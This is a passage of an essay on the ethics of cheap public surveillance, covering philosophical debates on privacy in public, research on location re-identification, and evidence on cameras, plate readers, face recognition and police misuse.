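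In 2007 the philosopher Jesper Ryberg asked how a surveillance camera differs from an old woman named Mrs. Aremac ("camera" spelled backward). Guelke quotes the story at length in *Privacy in Public Places and Counter-Terrorism Investigations*. Mrs. Aremac lives on the third floor in the center of town and, because of her legs, can no longer take part in public life. Every morning someone helps her to an armchair in a bay window, and she watches the street until evening. She does nothing wrong, and Ryberg argued that a camera watching the same street from the third floor to prevent crime does not violate anyone's right to privacy either. He accepted that people have legitimate interests in privacy in public and that cameras might be wrong for other reasons.

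Annabelle Lever (2007), in *Mrs. Aremac and the Camera*, rejects Ryberg's claim that any moral difference must lie in how Mrs. Aremac and the camera operate. Mrs. Aremac watches because she has no other way to take part in the life of the street, and she does so without affecting what other people can do. Police install cameras to affect people, by catching or deterring some of them, and may have other ways to prevent crime.

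Lever adds that whether someone invades privacy can depend on whether they have permission as well as on what they see. She mentions an American case in which a doctor brought an assistant to a home birth without asking the mother. An assistant the mother had agreed to could have seen the same things without invading her privacy. Lever argues that, in the same way, a government that posts a police sentry at the end of Mrs. Aremac's street needs a justification that Mrs. Aremac does not.

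Ryberg answered this kind of objection by arguing that few people think a police officer violates anyone's rights by walking the streets and watching for crime. Lever replies that an officer on the beat can also help people defend themselves, while camera surveillance seems to treat them only as objects of scrutiny. If cameras imply that everyone is a potential criminal, she thinks they degrade people who have given no grounds for suspicion. But she is "genuinely uncertain" whether cameras do imply this, and it seems doubtful, since a bank that locks its vault overnight does not imply that everyone in town is a potential robber.

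Benjamin Goold also replied to Ryberg, and restated his view in *CCTV and Human Rights* (2010). He argues that observation by camera is usually longer and more intense than a stranger's glance, and is backed by the power of the state. People in the street can't see or question whoever is behind the camera, and don't know who will keep the pictures. Goold quotes the philosopher and criminologist Andrew von Hirsch, who compared this to going about one's business in front of a one-way mirror.

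The mirror comparison does not distinguish the camera from Mrs. Aremac, because she is also hidden from the street. Ryberg made this point himself and inferred that secrecy alone does not make a camera violate privacy rights. Lever responds that private citizens may keep secrets that public authorities may not. For instance, voters should be able to cast secret ballots, but their representatives should generally vote publicly.

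Goold and Lever are right that a government must justify watching people in a way that a lonely neighbor need not. But most of their reasons would apply equally to a constable with binoculars in 1950. Those reasons show that it matters who is watching and why, but not that ease matters. Only Lever addresses ease directly, by noting that Mrs. Aremac daydreams and looks without seeing, which a camera never does. Altering the story one step at a time helps show what else ease changes.

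### More windows and a shared index

Suppose someone like Mrs. Aremac sat at every window in the city. Each would watch her own stretch of street, forget most of what she saw by evening and tell nobody. A woman walking to the clinic would pass two hundred watchers instead of one. She might feel more exposed, but nobody could find out much more about her than before, because no watcher would see more than a minute of her walk.

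If every watcher now had a perfect memory, the woman's walk would become recoverable but remain obscure. Anyone could find out where she went on a particular Tuesday, but only by going from door to door and describing her. This would take days, so only somebody with a strong reason would do it.

Next, the watchers start writing each passer-by's name, the place and the time on cards, and filing the cards by name in one cabinet. Each watcher sees only what she saw before, but whoever opens the cabinet can read the woman's whole walk in a few minutes, along with every other walk she has taken for years. Although each card records only what anyone could have seen, no passer-by could have seen everything in the file, so the watchers can't defend the file on that ground. People who never minded being watched from the windows could reasonably object to being recorded in it.

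Finally, the police get a key. They can detain or question the woman, which the watchers could not, so Lever's points about power now fully apply. But an employer or a violent former husband with a key could also do her serious harm, so the cabinet would need a justification even if no government were involved.

Guelke draws the line elsewhere, between Mrs. Aremac, who leaves people alone, and a stalker, who disrupts someone's life even by only watching. He thinks plate readers cause the stalker's kind of problem if police successfully use them to track somebody's movements. On his view, an unopened cabinet is closer to Mrs. Aremac than to the stalker. But anyone with a key could use it to trace the woman's movements over last year without leaving the office, and she would have no chance to notice.

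### A protection that came about by accident

Even if automated surveillance takes something away from people, they may have had no claim to keep it, since nobody decided that following strangers should be expensive. The R Street Institute, a think tank, points out that cars also upset older expectations of quiet and privacy, by bringing door-to-door salesmen to people's homes at dinnertime. Society adjusted because the wealth and freedom that cars brought outweighed what people lost.

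The fact that a benefit arose by accident does not settle whether others may remove it. If a hill happens to shelter a village from floods, a mining company that levels it can't excuse the flooded houses by saying that nobody built the hill to protect them. But if a tree happens to shade a neighbor's porch, its owner can probably cut it down without owing the neighbor anything. Both benefits are accidental, but the cases differ in how much people depend on the benefit and how badly off they are without it.

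The argument therefore needs a narrower last premise, that removing an accidental protection needs a justification when the protection guarded something important. The comparison with cars fits this version well. Society accepted the loss of quiet because cars brought something worth more, and cameras might have a justification too. Critics of surveillance still have to show that the difficulty of watching people guarded something more like the village than the shaded porch.

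### How a few sightings single someone out

Aggregation is the plainest reason to think that making surveillance easier makes it morally different. Reiman observes that people have privacy partly because their public activities are scattered over space and time. Someone who gathers information about a driver's public activities can learn who her friends are and what she does for fun, and from that infer whether she is punctual or faithful. Anyone who thinks of privacy only as what doors and curtains protect will miss this loss, because each piece of information was already public.

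A few sightings can be enough to single someone out. Suppose that each sighting, such as "near the station at eight on Monday", fits one person in a hundred, and that sightings are independent. In a city of a million people, one sighting leaves 10,000 candidates, two leave 100, and three leave about one. Real movements are not independent, because couples and colleagues travel together, so researchers have measured the effect in records of actual movements.

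Researchers use a quantity called unicity to measure how easily people can be singled out from location records. They pick a few random points (places with times) from each person's record and check whether anyone else's record contains all of them. Unicity is the share of people who have no such match. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points singled out 95% of the 1.5 million people in a set of mobile phone records.

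Critics said that the figure was high only because the dataset was small. One of them, Khaled El Emam, estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of about 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested the objection on three months of phone records from a million people. The records gave only the hour and the phone antenna, which located people to within about a square kilometer. The larger dataset reduced the risk only slightly, as three points singled out 98% of people in a sample of 100,000 and 93% in the full million.

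"The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets" uses a model to estimate unicity, the share of people who can be singled out from a few known times and places, in populations larger than a million. The estimate is 93% for four points in a population of 60 million. The paper also proves a lower bound that does not depend on the model. Unicity falls more and more slowly as a dataset grows, so extending its latest rate of decline in a straight line can't overestimate it. This yields at least 22% for four points and 87% for five. The proof assumes that different people's movements are independent, which is only roughly true.

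El Emam's method instead treats everyone in the large dataset as either unique or identical to exactly one other person, which gives the lowest estimate possible. When Farzanehfar and colleagues used it to predict two-point unicity among a million people from a sample of 200,000, it gave 30%, while the measured figure was about 70%.

The share of people that a few location points can single out varies with the data. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) examined records of 100,000 people in Japan and found that one point singled out about 13% of them and two points about 97%. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of people in phone records from Shenzhen, and that further points raised this only to about 80%.

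To put a name to a unique record, someone still has to know from another source that a particular person was at those places. But a colleague who knows where someone was on four occasions could often pick out that person's trail even with the name removed, which is a further problem for Kaplan's plan to store names separately. Police can already trace a plate to the vehicle's owner, so aggregating plate records adds everything the trail reveals about that person.

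A detective who infers an affair from three chance sightings seems to wrong nobody, because the detective is only thinking about public facts that chance provided. A license plate reader network differs because it also collects the sightings. One driver in Norfolk was recorded about 475 times, although no officer suspected the driver of anything, and an officer who reads those records can learn things that no witness knew.

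Reiman adds a reason not to judge each system separately. People can tolerate monitoring in one area of life as long as they can escape it in another. Each new system looks fairly harmless by itself, but it leaves people one fewer place to escape to, so the combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects.

### Having to choose whom to follow

Because tailing people was expensive, police also had to choose whom to follow, and they usually had a reason for their choice. Losing that restraint could matter even if no record reveals anything intimate.

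The legal scholar Ric Simmons, in *Ending the Zero-Sum Game*, calls this the "channeling" argument and rejects it. He complains that judges treat low cost as a mark against a technique, when a cheaper and more accurate method of catching criminals is a benefit to everyone who pays for policing. He weighs techniques with a formula:

(police cost + privacy cost) × productivity = benefit

The benefit of surveillance is the chance of obtaining useful evidence or preventing a crime, weighted by how serious the crime is. If police can get the same evidence for less money without intruding further, productivity rises and society gains. Simmons thinks courts should look at how much a technique actually intrudes, because its price is too crude a guide to that. Cheaper surveillance does not always become more widespread, and widespread surveillance does not always intrude enough to require a warrant.

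His formula can also show why selectivity matters. The table uses invented numbers. Tailing someone costs police 1,000 units, while cheap tracking costs one. The person loses 100 units of privacy either way. Half of the ten original suspects are guilty, and so is one in a thousand other people. Finding a guilty person is worth 5,000 units.

| | Police cost | Privacy cost | Benefit | Productivity |
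|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailing ten suspects | 10,000 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 2.3 |
| Cheaply tracking the same ten | 10 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 24.8 |
| Cheaply tracking 10,000 people | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 75,000 | 0.07 |

Simmons is right about the ten suspects, for whom the cheap method is about eleven times as productive as tailing. But a police department with a budget of 10,000 units could instead track 10,000 people. It would find three times as many offenders as by tailing ten, for the same money, but the loss of privacy would outweigh the benefit. Simmons expects police to favor intrusive techniques because the loss of privacy falls on the people being watched and not on the department. When surveillance was expensive, police budgets limited it anyway.

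This result depends on valuing the privacy loss at 100 units. If it were one unit, tracking 10,000 people would be more productive than tailing ten, though still far less productive than cheaply tracking the ten. Simmons says that reasonable people will disagree about such values. He also grants that it is hard to treat a city covered in cameras as no more intrusive than a patrolling officer, and that a month of GPS tracking might reveal so much that the privacy loss outweighs the savings. American lawyers call this idea the mosaic theory. His case for efficiency therefore supports a rule that makes police choose their targets, since the cheap method was most productive when they used it only on the original ten.

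One drawback of selective surveillance is that operators who had to choose whom to watch often chose by prejudice. A system that records everybody at least treats them alike when it collects information. But officers still choose whose record to open and whom to stop, and prejudice can affect those choices.

### Finding an offense for anyone

In Lever's account of ordinary policing, officers need evidence of a crime before they subject someone to special scrutiny. A large enough archive lets them choose a person first and then look for an offense. Suppose that cameras record 10,000 people a day dropping litter or crossing against the light, and that police can issue 200 tickets. One ticket goes to a woman who crossed against the light and who had also organized a protest against the mayor. Because the ticket is accurate and lawful, she would have trouble proving that anyone had singled her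 out.

An officer who wanted to harass an organizer once had to follow her until she committed an offense, or invent one. An archive of everyone's small offenses gives officials a plausible reason to punish almost anybody, so they have power over people even when they punish no one.

The same cheap technology also gives citizens power over officials. A bystander with a phone filmed the Seattle officer punching a teenager, and limits on recording in public could protect such officers. Lever warns against any account of privacy that would "insulate the powerful from collective scrutiny". She would hold governments and citizens to different standards, because officials act with public authority and must answer to the public for how they use it.

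Phones do not give citizens the same power as a camera network, because the Seattle bystander could not have looked up where the officer had driven during the previous month. Brincker, in *Privacy in public and the contextual conditions of agency*, observes that new technologies often erode "old de facto limitations of access" while creating new barriers to knowledge that favor one side. Opening the police archive to everyone would end that imbalance, but it would also give the violent former husband access. Citizens can keep the power to film officers on duty without anyone keeping a file on every driver.

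### Reiman's informational panopticon

Reiman wrote about plans for "intelligent" highways that would record where and when people drove. He took Bentham's panopticon as his model because it makes every prisoner visible from a single point. He expected highway records to join those of banks, telephone companies and tax authorities in an "informational panopticon", and he described four risks.

The most familiar danger is that other people will use what they learn from surveillance to control someone, by denying them a job, blackmailing them or shunning them. One can object that people of strong character would ignore the pressure. Reiman answers that laws have to suit people as they are, that ostracism for harmless unconventional behavior is unjust even to those who can bear it, and that people need privacy while they develop a strong character.

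The next risk does not depend on anyone's reaction. In a fully monitored world, nobody can drive to a friend's house without leaving a record, and Reiman counts the loss of that option as a loss of freedom in itself. He is right that an option has disappeared, but new technology removes options all the time, and many of them matter little. Nobody can now withdraw money from a bank without creating a record, and few people feel less free for it. The loss matters when the record changes what the act means to the person, as it might for someone visiting a clinic or a mosque.

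Reiman also regards total visibility as an insult. When people let each other withdraw from view, they acknowledge that each of them owns herself. A prison suspends this ownership because the prisoner has committed a crime, and treating everyone's movements as data treats innocent people the same way. However, whether a practice insults people depends partly on how they understand it. Drivers have displayed number plates for generations, and Guelke thinks we accept that we have little right to anonymity on the road. A searchable history of every trip demands much more of drivers than a plate does, but it would be hard to show that it insults someone who accepts it because it helps recover stolen cars.

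Finally, Reiman fears that people who grow up under constant observation will become childish and conventional, with no inner life from which to criticize society. He calls this the most speculative of the four risks. His main illustration is the film *Demolition Man*, whose characters live under such surveillance and talk like children. The film isn't evidence that this would happen, and people in villages where everyone knew everyone's business were not noticeably childish. Still, villagers could escape observation by moving away, which would not work against a national surveillance network.

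### Enforcing every rule

In July 2026, Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney, who wrote a book on how surveillance changes behavior, published *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* on Schneier on Security. Their argument is about what happens when a government can enforce all its rules. They imagine every other law being enforced the way automated cameras enforce speed limits. A system would notice someone shoplifting, littering or jaywalking, add it to their official record and fine them on the spot. Part of this already happens in China. The authorities had blacklisted a man named Lao Duan over unpaid loans. When he came to a major intersection in Beijing, cameras recognized him, and a large electronic billboard displayed his face, name and identity number with a message that he was untrustworthy.

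Schneier and Penney worry less about fines than about how surveillance could keep laws from changing. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana were once both illegal and widely considered immoral. Many people came to see them as moral before legislators changed the law. For that to happen, some people had to break the law openly enough for others to see that it did no harm. If cameras had caught every one of them, there might have been no examples to change anyone's mind.

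Unlike a complaint about tyranny, this argument applies even if every official is honest, the software makes no errors, and the police enforce laws that a majority supports. The harm arises because the majority is sometimes wrong and has no perfect way to find out.

Perfect enforcement could also speed up reform. If drivers got a ticket every time they exceeded the speed limit by two miles an hour, voters would soon demand a higher limit. Under lax enforcement, a bad law can survive because it seldom bothers anyone. But this reply only works for laws that most people break. If a law targets a minority, the majority would never get the tickets and would see fewer of the people who did.

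A better objection is that the leeway also protects conduct that nobody should want to become normal. Drunk drivers and men who beat their wives benefited from weak enforcement too, and society learned nothing from them that was worth the harm they did. The argument therefore supports lax enforcement of rules about consensual or harmless behavior, but not of every rule. Schneier and Penney also overstate their case when they write that social progress becomes "impossible" to the extent that surveillance deters such experiments. People can argue for changing a law without breaking it, and can look at countries that have already changed theirs, though reform would be slower and reformers would have less evidence to cite.

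### If nobody could misuse the system

Many people would accept most of these worries and still blame the misuse of cameras, not the cameras themselves. They would punish an officer who used the network to stalk a former girlfriend, but keep the network. Reiman replies that rules never fully protect people once a record of everyone's movements exists. How often officers abuse these systems is a factual question, but even rare abuse is a risk that the people recorded did not choose.

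Suppose, however, that misuse were impossible. Nobody could open a record without a lawful purpose, the data would never leak, the software would never make mistakes, and everyone would know this. The risks from blackmail and from the former husband with a key would disappear. Most of the argument from aggregation would no longer apply either, but some of it would remain, because an officer with a lawful purpose would still learn things about bystanders. For example, an officer searching for everyone who was at the clinic when the nurse was stabbed would find out which patients were there.

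Police would have to choose whom to follow only if the rules required it. If "lawful purpose" means a reason to suspect a particular person, the law restores the limit that expense used to impose. If it means anything that might help to reduce crime, officers can search for whomever they like without misusing the system. Similarly, the protest organizer's ticket counts as misuse only if the rules cover how police choose among offenders as well as whether an offense took place. People who say that the wrong lies in misuse therefore still have to define proper use. Much of that definition could go unwritten when surveillance was expensive, because police had to choose whom to follow.

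Even if the records were perfectly guarded, people would still lose the ability to act unrecorded, so that risk of Reiman's would remain in full. The loss matters little for most journeys and a good deal for a few. The insult of being monitored would be weaker if people trusted those guarding the records. Reiman's fear that surveillance would make the public childish and conventional would depend on whether people still felt watched.

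Safeguards against misuse weaken Schneier and Penney's argument the least, because such a system is meant to enforce the law accurately. Such safeguards would not protect a couple whose relationship is illegal, and a system that worked better would find the couple sooner. To protect such couples, a legislature would have to limit which laws the cameras may be used to enforce, or leave some places without cameras.

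## What is known about the effects of cheap surveillance

Real camera networks have flaws in both their safeguards and their effectiveness. Police buy them mainly to fight crime, and researchers have studied whether ordinary cameras reduce crime much more than they have studied camera systems that identify people and search footage.

### Ordinary cameras and crime

*CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) pooled forty years of evaluations of closed-circuit cameras and found a modest but statistically significant fall in crime of about 13% relative to comparison areas. The largest and most consistent reductions were in car parks, but crime also fell in residential areas. A 2020 follow-up by the same four researchers drew on 76 studies. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, it included only studies that measured crime before and after cameras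 were installed, in both the area with cameras and a comparison area.

Comparison areas matter because crime rises and falls for many reasons. Studies that use them can still overstate the effect of cameras, since officials often put cameras where crime has just peaked and would have fallen anyway. Some newer studies avoid this by assigning cameras at random, but most do not. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades reviews of this kind, rates its confidence in the review by Piza and colleagues as low.

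Cameras worked better when somebody actively monitored them and when they were combined with other measures. This is some reason to expect that software, which can monitor every screen, would reduce crime further. But a human operator who sees a fight can judge whether it is serious and guide the officers who respond. An alert from software also won't prevent a crime if no officer is free to respond.

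### License plate readers and car theft

The strongest early studies of license plate readers tested cameras mounted on patrol cars. In one randomized experiment, Cynthia Lum and colleagues sent patrols with readers to places where many cars were stolen, and detected no effect on theft. *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (2012) describes another, in which police recovered more stolen vehicles and made more arrests, but thefts did not decline.

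Fixed license plate readers record every passing car around the clock. Koper and Lum (2019), in *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations*, studied investigations in a city that had installed nearly 100 of them (Charlotte, North Carolina, according to Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*). Police there solved more car thefts and robberies in the areas with the most cameras. But once Koper and Lum accounted for differences between the cases, the improvement could have been due to chance.

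In the summer of 2026 the criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams released a much larger study. According to their article in City Journal, they compared monthly crime figures from 216 police agencies, before and after each switched on its first fixed reader, with those from about 1,800 agencies of similar size. (Reason Foundation gives the number of comparison jurisdictions as 3,108.) They attribute only the difference between the two groups to the cameras. For example, if thefts fell from 100 to 84 a month in towns with new cameras and from 100 to 94 in towns without, the towns with cameras would have 10 fewer thefts than the expected 94, a reduction of about 11%.

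Mourtgos and Adams found the same figure, 11%, for vehicle theft in the first year. Police cleared about 16% more thefts by arrest. Nationally, police cleared 8.2% of vehicle thefts in 2023, so a 16% increase on that rate would mean roughly one more solved theft in every hundred. The cameras did not detectably raise the share of stolen cars recovered, but owners who got their cars back typically got them about six hours sooner.

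Mourtgos and Adams note that other property crime did not fall as much as car theft, though it probably would have if something else had been reducing crime across the board. But clearances had started to rise before the cameras were switched on. They attribute this to departments buying cameras as part of a broader push against car theft. Such a push could reduce car theft without reducing burglary, even without cameras, so the comparison with other property crime does not rule out that explanation. According to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026), the reduction was concentrated in the places with the most car theft. Those places are also the most likely to have made such a push. Flock supplied the installation dates but did not fund the research. The 11 percent reduction in car theft is the best available estimate for fixed readers, but it may be too high.

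Figures for a single city are much weaker evidence. Jalopnik's *5,000 Flock Cameras Cover Atlanta, Yet The Police Are Resolving Fewer Crimes* reports that Atlanta police cleared 9.9% of vehicle thefts in 2021, 3.9% in 2024 and 10.2% in 2025. Someone could argue from these numbers that the cameras failed or succeeded, depending on the years chosen. Much of the swing probably came from a wave of thefts of Kias, which had a security flaw. For the same reason, Cleveland's *Case Closure Rate Following Flock ALPR Implementation Report* (2026) left car theft out of its comparison of the years before and after the city installed plate readers.

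Flock has claimed that its license plate readers are instrumental in solving 10% of reported crime in the United States. Flock employees carried out the study behind this claim, and two academics oversaw it. One of the academics now questions how the study was done, according to 404 Media's *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*. Even an accurate count of the cases in which officers used a reader would not show how many of those cases would have gone unsolved without it.

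### Arrests and prevented crimes in London

London's police have published some of the most detailed figures on live face recognition. The table combines figures from three sources. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) summarizes an annual report. *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, also from the Metropolitan Police, gives the results of a pilot with fixed cameras. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) describes a trial by the railway police.

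| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| Fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
| British Transport Police trial, reported September 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | none directly |

The railway trial cost £320,000, or about 64 pence a face, and led directly to no arrests. It would have produced around 160 at the Metropolitan Police's rate of about one arrest for every 3,100 faces scanned. Differences in the watchlists or in who uses the stations might explain the gap. False alerts were rare everywhere, though BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten in the annual figures involved Black people. The force said the sample was too small to draw conclusions.

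Many of the people on the watchlists were already suspects or had missed a court date, so the cameras found them but did not solve the original case. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports that 549 of the 962 people arrested were wanted by the courts. The number of crimes prevented by the arrests depends on how long these people would otherwise have stayed free and how often they would have offended, and the police figures include neither. If all 962 would have been free for another six months and committed offenses at a rate of one a year each, the arrests prevented 481 offenses. If officers would have found them a month later anyway, the number falls to about 80.

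Some of those arrested had evaded ordinary policing for years. The annual report mentions a man wanted since 2015 for harassing a woman, and the Croydon cameras found a woman wanted in a 2004 assault case who had been at large for more than 20 years. But someone who has been free for two decades may pose little danger, so arresting the people who are hardest to catch does not always prevent the most harm.

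The Metropolitan Police also reported that crime in the Croydon pilot area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier. Their announcement gives no figure for a comparison area, so crime might have fallen by as much without the cameras. At one arrest every 35 minutes, the cameras were in use for about 100 hours, a little over 2% of the six months. Such short use could still have a lasting effect if it removed a few prolific offenders or frightened others away, but the year-on-year figure can't show that it did. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the force had not released its full evaluation. The force stated that the Croydon results "speak for themselves" in *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, which announced plans to bring fixed cameras to the West End.

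The 962 arrests probably prevented some crimes, but the published figures don't show whether it was dozens or hundreds. Over a quarter of the arrests concerned violence against women and girls, and it would be surprising if none of those suspects would have offended again. An opinion article in UnHerd (2026) makes the opposite mistake by calling the expansion unlikely to prevent any crime.

### Whether people change what they do

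The best-known evidence that surveillance deters lawful behavior is about reading online. In 2016 Jonathon Penney compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after Snowden's disclosures began in June 2013. Views dropped suddenly, by roughly 20 to 30% depending on how he measured the change, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, so if fear of surveillance caused the drop, it deterred people who were doing nothing wrong.

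The timing fits that explanation, but public interest in terrorism may have been fading for other reasons. To test this, Penney checked other groups of articles, which did not show the same pattern. He could not see who had stopped reading or ask them why.

It is unclear how far the finding about online reading after the Snowden disclosures applies to public spaces. People may be harder to deter in public, since a reader loses very little by not opening a web page, while a patient who avoids a clinic goes without treatment. People also get used to cameras they pass every day, whereas the Snowden disclosures were front-page news for weeks. On the other hand, being filmed at a protest can expose someone to an employer or the police, which reading an article at home usually does not.

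In a survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, which reported in 2019, 38% of people aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used live face recognition. Survey answers are a poor guide to behaviour, and some of these people would no doubt have gone anyway. The Metropolitan Police say that 85% of Londoners support their use of the technology. Both findings could be true, since a large majority may welcome the cameras even if a minority stays at home. Kaplan's worry about cataloguing protesters concerns that minority.

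A better test would compare turnout at similar protests with and without face recognition. But police do not assign cameras to protests at random, and they tend to expect trouble at the ones they choose. Their choices can also be hard to study. The Metropolitan Police, when asked why it had not used face recognition at a large march in central London, replied that its policy does not require a record of decisions not to use it. Without such records, outsiders cannot easily check whether the force treats marches by different political groups alike.

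### Unrest and face recognition in China

The most ambitious study of political use, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), examines whether unrest leads Chinese local governments to buy face recognition, and whether the purchases then reduce unrest. It covers 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of events extracted from news reports. It matches these by place and date with almost three million government contracts, including 28,023 purchases by police and other security agencies from face recognition companies.

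Security agencies bought more face recognition software in the quarter after an episode of unrest. They also bought more high-resolution cameras, which suggests that they intended to use the software and not just to impress their superiors by buying it.

Officials buy face recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used weather conditions that make protests more likely, since officials can't choose the weather. They found that the same weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology, as would be expected if face recognition suppresses unrest. Face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so the result does not seem to come from some places simply being richer or more modern.

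Beraja and colleagues also found that security agencies that had bought more face recognition later hired fewer police, and that a larger share of their hires went into skilled desk jobs. This is direct evidence that software can replace some of the labor that used to limit surveillance.

The study records purchases, so it can't show whether people stayed home out of fear or police detained organizers beforehand. Places that bought software also bought cameras, so the effect may come from both together. News reports can miss events in a country that censors its press, though the researchers argue that censors mostly allow reports of local unrest, and they found similar levels in counts from Radio Free Asia. They do not claim that face recognition is the main reason for China's political stability. The result also doesn't show what would happen in a country where courts can release protesters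 and newspapers can report their arrests.

Police have also used face recognition against individual peaceful protesters. In 2019, officers in Moscow used it to find Nikolay Glukhin, who had traveled on the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled against Russia. A case like this shows that police can find one peaceful protester in a city of millions, but not how many other people decided against protesting because of surveillance.

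### Officers who searched for people they knew

A police chief tracked his former girlfriend, Marci Bakely, by looking up her license plate. She lives in a small city in Georgia, 15 miles from the town where he worked. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) reports that he searched for her and her teenage daughter about 600 times, often between midnight and four in the morning. Bakely could not understand how he always seemed to know where she was. She installed three cameras around her home, checked her walls with a hidden-camera detector and took her car to a mechanic three times to look for a tracker. To follow her in person, he would have had to leave his job for days at a time or explain himself to the officers he sent. He died before his trial on charges that included stalking.

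The Post found that authorities had accused at least 50 officers of misusing plate readers or charged them with doing so. In 26 cases, investigators said the officers were tracking wives, girlfriends, exes, their exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. In one case, a Wisconsin officer allegedly used Flock's plate readers to check whether his girlfriend had gone to an abortion clinic, then called the clinic to try to get her medical records. He has pleaded not guilty to misconduct in office.

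Flock says officers who misuse its system are a small share of its 140,000 active users. The Post's cases include 46 that involved Flock, or about one user in 3,000, but that counts only officers who were caught. Systematic audits of older police databases suggest the real share could be much higher. According to City Journal, Minnesota's legislative auditor found in 2013 that over half of the 11,000 people using the state's police databases had run searches that looked improper. A search that looks improper may not be misuse, and those databases held driver records, not people's movements.

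By December 2026 the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) listed 279 incidents. These include stalking, wrongful stops, searches by people without authority and companies keeping data too long, so the total is not a count of rogue officers. Nearly fifty entries date from September 2026, the month after the Post's investigation. Officers' conduct probably didn't worsen enough in a few weeks to explain that number. Several cases came to light because reporters requested records or a department examined its own, so the total partly depends on how hard people looked for abuse.

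Because each search takes so little effort, a single officer can run thousands before anyone notices. Prosecutors in Indiana allege that a sheriff's deputy illegally searched for his wife, an ex-girlfriend and other people he knew more than 6,000 times. In Lufkin, Texas, an officer allegedly ran over 10,000 searches on an ex-girlfriend and her acquaintances.

Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, has weighed such cases against the more than one million criminal investigations the company says it supported in a year, and called it "a trade-off that I can make". This is the kind of risk Macnish warned about, because Langley makes the decision and his company earns the money, while women like Bakely are harmed.

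### What the search logs show

Plate-reader systems normally log each search with the officer's name and a stated reason. In principle, this makes an officer who misuses the system easier to catch than one who parks outside somebody's house, but the logs often contain little detail. In Norfolk, three entries ("cj", "stolen" and "inv") account for nearly a third of 230,000 searches. City Journal reports that officers in one Missouri city explained 85% of their searches with a single word and tied fewer than 3% to a criminal case. California's state auditor examined four agencies in 2020 and found that none had ever audited any of its searches.

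The people who check the logs may also misuse the system. Bakely's ex-boyfriend ran his department. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal affairs detective who had been investigating a colleague's misuse of plate readers. The charges concerned twenty searches that the detective had run himself and labeled "test" or "training".

Victims have sometimes discovered misuse that supervisors missed. Another Milwaukee officer allegedly tracked his partner and one of the partner's exes nearly 180 times in two months. According to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, this surfaced only after they looked up their own plates on Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects published logs. The site later complained in *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse* that Flock had removed names and plates from the logs that agencies share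 across its network. This can protect people under investigation, but it also takes away the only warning some victims had. Automatic checks for misuse may partly make up for this. Flock introduced an optional one in April 2026, and a Georgia department that used it fired five officers that summer.

Logs and audits have also exposed illegal searches made for an agency's purposes. In 2025 the Illinois secretary of state examined a sample of records and found that police had shared Flock data with federal immigration agents, which state law forbids. City Journal does not give the number of searches, and a sample may not show how much sharing took place. In Pflugerville, Texas, a resident's request for records revealed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorized access to the city's data, and the city shut its cameras down.

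Officers' search terms can also reveal prejudice. Techdirt reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that more than 80 agencies had used language that stereotypes Romani people in their searches. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) adds that some searches mention a target's race or signs of political affiliation. Operators in the British control rooms also picked people out by appearance, but they could only follow whoever was on their screens at the time.

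Some people have been harmed even when officers used the system for its intended purpose. In Bow Mar, Colorado, a camera recorded a woman's truck passing through town at about the time someone stole a package. According to Reason Foundation, an officer issued her a summons on that basis and declined to look at video that supported her account. She spent two weeks gathering evidence before the department dropped the case. The camera had read her plate correctly, but the officer wrongly took her presence in town as evidence that she had stolen the package.

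### Measured effects and conjecture

Researchers have found that ordinary cameras modestly reduce crime and, with less certainty, that fixed plate readers reduce car theft. They have also found that people read less about sensitive topics online after the Snowden disclosures, and that unrest was weaker in Chinese localities that bought more face recognition. London's counts of arrests and false alerts don't measure the cameras' effect on crime.

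There are documented cases of stalking by officers, unlawful sharing of data with immigration agents, and use of face recognition against peaceful protesters. These cases give a minimum number of abuses, but nobody knows the rate because most searches have never been independently checked. An external audit of a random sample of searches could estimate the rate fairly cheaply.

Cameras in democracies may keep many people away from clinics or protests, and may slow the reform of bad laws, but this remains conjecture. The claim in Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* that live face recognition has helped to reduce murders in London is also conjecture. All of these effects are plausible, but researchers cannot count the people who stayed at home or the murders that did not happen, because they leave no record.

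## When the US Constitution treats watching in public as a search

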